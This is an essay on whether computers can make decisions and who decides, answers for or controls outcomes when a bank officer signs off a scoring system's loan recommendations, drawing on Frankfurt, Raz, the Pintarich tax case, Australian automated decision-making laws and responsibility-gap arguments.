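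List goes further in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that we should ask whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, rather than look for a mysterious property or ask whether its program is unpredictable. Frank Martela (2025) applied a similar test in *Artificial intelligence and free will*. One of his examples was Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to set itself tasks in the video game Minecraft and writes code to carry them out. He concluded that such agents have functional free will, meaning that we need to assume they have goals and make choices to understand what they do, whatever the underlying physics.

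Voyager's designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. It could put off finding iron until it had made a better tool, but it is much less clear that it could have rejected that aim. Current AI models do refuse some requests. Someone who believes that only humans can make decisions will reply that training produced the refusals, but a loan officer's upbringing and professional training also helped to produce her standards, so the same argument could rule out her decisions too.

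Random variation doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a language model reads the same loan file 100 times and recommends approval in 70 runs and refusal in 30. It could have recommended something else in any run, but only as a die could have landed differently. The argument concerns the ability to decline for a reason. A model shows something closer to that if it changes its recommendation when the file also shows that the applicant's rent will double, especially if nobody told it to consider rent. The claim that computation can't do this is therefore convincing for a fixed scoring formula but much less certain for an advanced agent.

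### Does a decision need an alternative?

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) casts doubt on the requirement that a person could have declined. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black can tell and will make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

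Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but if his example works, Jones also made a decision when he could not have made a different one. The third step of the argument would then fail, and the rest would depend on whether machines understand reasons.

Critics of Frankfurt's example ask how Black knows what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example already assumes that his decision was inevitable, which is a large part of the dispute. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently before Black had time to act. Others point out that Jones could at least have *begun* to decide differently and so forced Black to step in, although it's doubtful that such a small alternative could matter so much.

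A bank could create a similar situation by installing software that silently cancels any attempt to refuse a recommended loan. An officer who studies the file, decides to approve the loan and never discovers the block has made up her own mind. This differs slightly from Frankfurt's case, because she could still have decided to refuse, although her refusal would have had no effect. She would pass most philosophical tests of deciding but fail the legal tests that require authority to change the outcome. That requirement is reasonable, since she couldn't have corrected a mistake.

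### Do people meet the standard?

A demanding account of free choice might imply that people, like computers, have never decided anything. If everything in the officer's brain follows from earlier causes, then with exactly the same past she would have refused the applicant every time. In that case, she could not have declined in the strictest sense, and the same would be true of everyone else.

Many philosophers avoid this by giving the phrase a weaker meaning. In this sense, the officer could have declined to act on the 60 per cent figure if she would have approved the loan given a strong enough reason. This fits ordinary talk about choice and is compatible with a brain that obeys the laws of physics. But it also makes it easier for a machine to qualify, because a program can be built that would have given a different output had the case been different. A defender who wants to include every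 ordinary human decision and exclude every possible machine therefore has to rely mainly on understanding.

People understand their own reasons imperfectly too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Their explanations failed in much the same way as those of the language models that had learned to answer A.

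Defenders can reply that a person who acts by habit or misreads her own motives still has the ability to understand reasons. The Vatican takes this view, treating rationality as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". It also holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on her skills, so an unconscious patient has the same dignity as a judge. This answers the worry that a high standard of deciding would demean people who don't meet it, but it doesn't show that a person decided on a particular occasion, because she may not have used her ability then.

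### The tax letter nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether a decision needs thought behind it. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich and, according to the officer's notes, agreed to accept payment of the tax while the office considered the interest.

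The officer then typed some information into a template, and a computer produced a letter and sent it out. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this "payout figure" included interest. The officer hadn't read the letter and couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said there had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

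Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the rest of his debt, so the office had no power to decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but they disagreed about whether anyone had decided to accept the lump sum on those terms.

Two of the judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had reached a conclusion only about the payment date, not about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much of it. The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair.

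Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought a court should ask whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter, then signed and sent it without noticing a typing error, the tax office couldn't have disowned it. Kerr saw no difference when a template introduced the error. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter.

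Kerr wrote that the usual expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian agencies already relied on automated systems for large numbers of decisions, and a 2011 law on business names let a computer's decision count as the agency's own. He also cited a case in which two organisations applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the local council had refused the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal.

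The majority considered the polo case too different to help Pintarich, but accepted that a decision may not require a mental process in every context. Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

*Pintarich* gives only limited support to the claim that machines can't decide. Nobody argued that the computer had decided to cancel the interest. The judges were interpreting a law that let the tax commissioner do so only if he was "satisfied" of certain things, and they required a mental process without discussing free will or what it takes to understand a reason. The majority's view gives an applicant some assurance that a decision involves thought. Kerr's view gives better protection to someone who has received a letter and relied on it, and it gives the tax office more reason to read its letters before sending them.

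### Automated discretion in Australia

Parliament can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by passing a law that gives a computer's output the force of a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that they need express authority of this kind if a system will itself make an administrative decision.

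One such law concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians. Parliament passed the law on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The government had presented the automation as routine, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gave processing claims and payments as examples. An amendment required the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

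The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected in June that the bill went much further, expressly allowing computers to make decisions that involve "discretion" and "evaluative" judgement. These could include who gets funding and what support a person needs. The university was less worried about simple decisions, since a calculator is faster and more reliable than a person at a long sum. Discretionary decisions have no single right answer, so someone has to weigh the factors for and against.

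This is close to the distinction between reckoning and judgement, but the university's objection doesn't depend on proving that computers can't judge. The university could accept Dennett's view of the mind and still think that a particular program weighs a disabled person's needs badly. The law doesn't show that computers can judge either, because Parliament can't give a system an understanding of anyone's needs by making its output legally binding.

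Australia was also considering broader rules, largely because of Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that wrongly found that at least 450,000 people owed the government money. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation, which ended in January 2025, on a common framework for automated decisions in government services. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill for a mandatory framework. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still developing its own framework, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

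### What the argument means for sign-off

People often use the argument to defend keeping a person in charge of decisions. But if deciding requires weighing reasons, a person who approves a recommendation without weighing any hasn't made a decision, and neither has the computer. The careful loan officer, who reads every file, decides all 1,000 applications, while the hurried officer decides only the 100 she reads. Being human made her able to decide the other 900, but she didn't use that ability.

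The hurried officer could reasonably reply that she knows the computer is right 95 per cent of the time and that she has no time to do better. If so, she signs for a reason she understands and could have rejected. People make sensible decisions of this kind when they take a doctor's advice without studying medicine.

She has made a decision, but only to rely on the computer. She would have made the same decision whoever the applicants were, and she formed no view about whether any of the 900 should get a loan. The *Pintarich* majority drew a similar distinction when they found that the tax officer had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. By their reasoning, a conclusion on one matter doesn't count as a conclusion on another just because both matters appear in the same letter.

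On this argument, the officer can make the decision while agreeing with the computer and, if Frankfurt is right, even without the power to overrule it. If she reads a file, sees why the repayments would be too high and signs the recommended refusal, she has decided to refuse the loan. She also doesn't have to judge well, and might decide every case herself while making more mistakes than the computer.

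It is hard to tell afterwards which officer signed a particular refusal. If the applicant complains, the hurried officer can open his file for the first time, find the 60 per cent figure and sincerely give it as her reason. The shoppers with the identical stockings also gave reasons that had not guided their choices. A note she wrote before seeing the recommendation would be better evidence that she had weighed something.

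If computers can't make decisions, and the hurried officer didn't decide those 900 applications, then nobody decided them, although someone may still be responsible for their outcomes.

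## Who decided when a person merely agreed?

Suppose the hurried loan officer signs a recommended refusal without opening the file. There is a case for saying that she decided, that the computer did, that the bank did, or that nobody did. People who give different answers are often asking different questions. Some want to know what controlled the result, some want to know who chose it for a reason, and others want to know who has to answer for it.

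### Relying on a good adviser

The best argument that the officer decided is that relying on an adviser is itself a choice. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the method is random, so she can't blame the coin for the result. If she has to answer for a choice she left to a coin, the officer can hardly avoid answering for one she left to a computer that is right 95 per cent of the time.

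Relying on the computer may also be wiser than judging every file afresh. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify a person in submitting to someone else's will. The main part of his answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if people would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, to follow its directives than to weigh those reasons themselves. Raz also requires that acting on the right reasons matter more in that area than deciding for oneself, which is the independence condition. A matchmaker might find a woman a better husband than she would find alone, but most people would still want the woman to choose for herself.

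Raz was writing mainly about laws and commands, whereas the computer only recommends. But he thought expert advice about what to believe works in much the same way, as Quigley explains in *Against Deference to Authority* (2023). In both cases, the authority's conclusion replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being just one more reason to weigh.

There is a simple argument for this. Suppose the officer would get 90 per cent of the 1,000 files right on her own, the computer gets 95 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 140 files, of which the computer will be right in 95 and the officer in 45. Both will be wrong in five other files.

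| What she does when they disagree | Errors in 1,000 files |
|---|---|
| Follows her own judgement | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Follows the computer | 50 |

If a reviewer knows only that she and the computer disagree about a file, any compromise produces more errors than always following the computer.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, they would follow it only by luck. To rely on the computer in his sense, the officer needs good grounds to believe that

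- it gets more of these loans right than she would in the time she has;
- it aims at what she ought to aim at, which includes treating applicants fairly as well as avoiding defaults; and
- nothing makes it more important that she judge the case herself, such as a promise to applicants that a person will consider their circumstances.

To learn this, she needs the results of tests that compare the computer with the bank's staff, because she can't learn it from individual files. A confident manner can't replace those results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people see an AI as more knowledgeable, and defer to it more, when it shows its reasoning step by step.

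In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that anyone can meet Raz's requirement. She argues that his conditions give a person reason to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, not reason to believe that it is. She also points out that a false belief can explain an action without justifying it. If the computer's accuracy had fallen to 60 per cent and the bank hadn't told the officer, her trust might excuse her for signing, but it wouldn't make signing right.

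Raz's argument doesn't cover everyone who defers. A Polish counsellor who accepted a profile to avoid trouble with her supervisor also made a choice, but she made it to protect herself, not because the profile was likely to be right.

The main objection to saying that the bank employee who signed the refusal made the decision is that she chose to rely on the computer but didn't choose to refuse this applicant. If the bank expects her to finish 20 files an hour, she had little choice about relying on the computer either.

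### When to stop relying on it

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people should not let an AI's output replace their own reasons, even when the AI is more accurate. Because people can't see how the AI reached its conclusion, they may assume the conclusion already accounts for whatever they know. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no grounds for believing anything about the patient.

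Lange would let people defer by default to an AI that has proved itself, but has them withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds. For the loan officer, these might be that

- the applicant is self-employed, and the bank tested the computer only on people with salaries;
- the computer has repeatedly counted one-off bonuses as regular pay;
- a colleague who is about as reliable as the computer disagrees with it; or
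- the officer has a letter showing that the applicant's rent is about to double, which the computer probably didn't take into account.

Information the computer lacks could matter a great deal. Suppose that in 20 of the 140 files on which the officer and the computer disagree, she has a document it never received, and that she is right in 18 of them. If she follows her own judgement in those 20 and the computer in the other 120, she makes 34 errors, compared with 50 if she always follows the computer. (Both are wrong in five files, she is wrong in two of the 20, and the computer is wrong in 27 of the 120.) The simple argument for always following the computer depends on her being unable to tell one disagreement from another, but here she can use the extra documents to do so.

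Quigley reaches a similar conclusion about laws. Raz accepts that experts needn't defer within their own field, so a pharmacologist may judge for herself whether an illegal drug would be safe for her rare condition. But Quigley argues that people without expertise can also recognise when a rule has gone wrong. In one of his examples, a government restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A man lives at the edge of one district, a few streets from a relative in the next who is ill and badly cared for. He doesn't need to know any epidemiology to see that the boundary wasn't drawn with his case in mind.

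Quigley's solution is for a person to obey by habit but stop at certain "red lights". This is probably the most realistic description of a good officer with a long queue. She signs routine cases quickly and stops when she sees an unusual income or a letter about rent. However, she has to open the file to see any red lights, and the experiments on automation bias suggest she will miss some even then.

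Lange concludes that few current AI systems deserve this kind of deference, which requires a sustained record of accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to discover when a system has become unreliable. Medical imaging systems with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical testing come closest to meeting these requirements.

### A computer that answers to nobody

In the 900 files the hurried officer doesn't read, reversing the computer's recommendation would reverse the outcome every time, so its influence is 1, the highest possible value. This is the strongest argument that the system decided, and it doesn't depend on whether machines can make decisions in a philosophical sense, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without understanding heat. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officer has only formal authority over these 900 loans.

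The usual objection is that a computer can't be held accountable, because it can't lose its job, compensate the applicant or regret what happened. Some philosophers have questioned whether this will always be true. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, responds to the worry that if a sophisticated robot caused harm, nobody would be a suitable subject of punishment. It argues that there could be reasons to punish the robot itself. But the bank's scoring program is nothing like that robot. Its developers can correct it or switch it off, and neither would be a punishment in any ordinary sense.

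This objection shows that "the system decided" is a poor answer to give an applicant, who learns where the refusal came from but not whom he can hold to account. The answer is also convenient for the bank, because it draws attention away from the bank's choice of the system. But the objection doesn't show that the computer lacked control over the result.

### Moving the cut-off

The computer scores each applicant, and the bank's managers decide what score is high enough for it to recommend approval. Suppose that after a bad year they raise the cut-off from 600 to 620 out of a possible 1,000, and 60 of the 1,000 applicants have scores from 600 to 619. That one decision changes 60 recommendations from approval to refusal, three times as many as the officer overrides.

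The number of people who lose their loans depends on the officer. The hurried officer reads one file in ten, so she will probably sign about 54 of the 60 without reading them, and those 54 applicants will be refused instead of getting loans. The careful officer might approve 59 of the 60 whatever the computer recommends. Hardly anyone would then lose a loan, but her overrides would rise from 20 to 78, because 59 approvals that used to match the recommendation now go against it. (The one refusal used to be an override and now matches the recommendation.) Her managers would probably ask why. The bank's control over the outcomes therefore depends on its officers not using their power to override the computer.

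Managers also control the conditions in which an officer chooses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall an example in which a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot. If Jim refuses, the captain will have all the prisoners shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, because he arranged matters so that Jim had only terrible options. The bank's arrangement is far less sinister, but its managers decided that an officer can't offer a smaller loan and that she has three minutes for each file.

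It is hard to say that the bank decided, because its managers chose a rule rather than refusing a particular applicant. They knew that some people would score between 600 and 619, but not who those people were or why they wanted the money. If the computer gave an applicant a score of 610 because it had misread his payslip, nobody at the bank chose that score. The bank is also made up of many people. The directors set a target for losses, credit managers chose the cut-off, and an outside supplier may have built the program, so each can claim that someone else made the important choice.

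An organisation can still owe people an explanation for an outcome that none of its members chose. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that courts and government agencies have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions even when they use AI, which can make this harder. He gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A private bank has fewer duties than a tax authority, but where the law requires it to give reasons for a refusal, it can't meet that requirement by pointing to the system's supplier.

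### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the classic argument that sometimes nobody is responsible. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argues that this no longer works for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can't predict, even in principle, how they will behave. It would be unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

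Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and considers whether to blame its designers, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine itself. The designers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer didn't control which targets it chose, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, since someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

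A refused loan is a much smaller matter, and a person signed the refusal. But the people involved could make similar excuses. The officer didn't know that the computer had misread the payslip, her managers had never heard of the applicant, and the developers couldn't predict what the program would learn from data it received after they finished.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and maintains that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. One could defend this view by arguing that Sparrow treats the machine as two incompatible things. A machine that really makes its own decisions can be responsible for them, and otherwise it is a tool, so responsibility stays with the people who made and used it. Sparrow's defenders can answer that a machine might be independent enough to surprise its makers but too limited to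 deserve blame. Small children are often in that position, although their parents usually have some duty to supervise them.

The coin example is a better reply to Matthias. A person who tosses a coin can't predict how it will land, but she is still responsible for tossing it. Similarly, the bank can't predict which recommendations will be wrong, but it knows from experience that about 50 in every 1,000 will be, and it chose to accept that number. If the program keeps learning and its error rate could rise without warning, the bank has also chosen to accept that risk, and it can be at fault for failing to monitor the program.

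This reply leaves a much smaller gap. The bank might test its program thoroughly, monitor it every week and still wrongly refuse someone because of a fault nobody could reasonably have foreseen. There may be nobody to blame, as when an exceptional flood destroys a well-built bridge. The bank could still correct the mistake and compensate the applicant.

Others accept that there is a gap and try to fill it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone in a prestigious office agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a machine does, even if that agreement is her only connection with its actions. She would get the prestige in return for the risk. At the bank, a director could agree to answer for every unread refusal. Applicants would then know whom to complain to, and the director would have a strong motive to test the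 computer. But agreeing wouldn't make her the person who chose the refusals. The arrangement would also be unfair if the bank gave the duty to a junior employee who couldn't refuse it and had no power to change the system.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a description of a session on Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France plane in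 2009.

The loan officer could easily end up in this position. Suppose a newspaper reports that the bank has refused dozens of people because its computer misread their payslips. The bank finds that the officer signed the refusals within seconds, and dismisses her for failing to review them. Even if every fact in the dismissal letter is true, her replacement will probably sign the same refusals if given the same computer and the same three minutes per file. The Straits Times warns more generally that blaming the last person involved may not change how the system works.

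An operator who gets the blame isn't necessarily a crumple zone. The Uber test driver in Tempe worked in a badly designed system, but she was also watching television. One way to separate the operator's fault from the system's is to ask what other competent people would have done in the same job. If eight officers out of ten would have signed the refusals, the fault lies mostly in how the bank organised the work, but if only one in ten would have, the officer deserves more of the blame.

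### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. They extended this theory to processes that include machines, and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

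The *tracking* condition requires the system, meaning the software and the people who work with it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well but relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A loan program could make a similar mistake if many past defaulters had applied late at night and it learned to refuse people who did.

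The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it affects the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for one person to have the technical knowledge while another accepts the responsibility.

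The careful officer helps the bank meet both conditions. If the applicant's file contains a letter about his rent, she will take it into account even if the computer can't. She also understands the basis for each refusal and knows she will have to answer for it.

The result is less obvious for the 900 files that the hurried officer doesn't read. In those files, the bank responds only to reasons that the computer can take into account. This might be enough for small loans if the computer reliably responds to income and debts, but not if a fair decision also has to consider rent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system has to respond to them.

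The bank is most likely to fail on tracing. Suppose the developers know the program often misreads payslips from small employers, but assume the officer will catch the mistakes. The officer knows her name is on the letter, but believes the program reads payslips perfectly. Neither the developers nor the officer has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and consider it a responsibility gap. The gap Matthias describes comes from a machine that nobody could have understood, but the bank could close this one by telling the officer what the developers know and giving her time to act on it.

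Someone other than the officer could also satisfy the tracing condition. A credit-risk manager who knows the program's error rate and common mistakes, and accepts that she is answerable for its refusals, would satisfy it even if the officer never opened a file. The bank would then have meaningful control over its lending, although the person who signs had not reviewed the decisions in any meaningful way. An applicant might reasonably find this disappointing, because the two conditions require somebody to understand and answer for the system but don't require anybody to consider his application.

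An officer can also be responsible for a mistake because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that a pilot should check before flying that his equipment will let him do his job. By that reasoning, an officer who realises in her first week that she can't review a file in three minutes ought to tell her managers. If they ignore her, more of the responsibility passes to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

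### Controlling, choosing and answering

In an ordinary decision, one person controls the outcome, chooses it for a reason and answers for it. When a person only agrees with a computer, different parties can hold these three roles. The table shows which party might hold each role in four refusals at the bank.

| What happened | What controlled the outcome | Who chose to refuse this applicant | Who should answer for it |
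|---|---|---|---|
| The careful officer read the file and agreed | The officer's judgement | The officer | The officer and the bank |
| The hurried officer signed a sound recommendation unread | The computer, under the bank's rules | Nobody | The bank, and the officer if she had time to read the file |
| Managers raised the cut-off, and the officer signed unread | The new cut-off | Nobody; the managers chose only the rule | The managers |
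| The computer misread a payslip, and the officer signed unread | The computer's error | Nobody | The bank, and perhaps its supplier |

Nobody chose to refuse the applicant in the last three cases, but somebody should answer for each refusal. So "nobody decided" can be true in one sense without excusing anyone. The law often assigns responsibility in this way too. In the Benavides case, the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that nobody at the company had chosen.

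The officer can also be partly answerable for a refusal without deserving all the blame. She might owe the applicant an honest account of how little she did, while the bank owes him a proper review and any compensation. If the bank asks her to explain the refusal as though she had considered his case, it is asking her to answer for a decision she didn't make.
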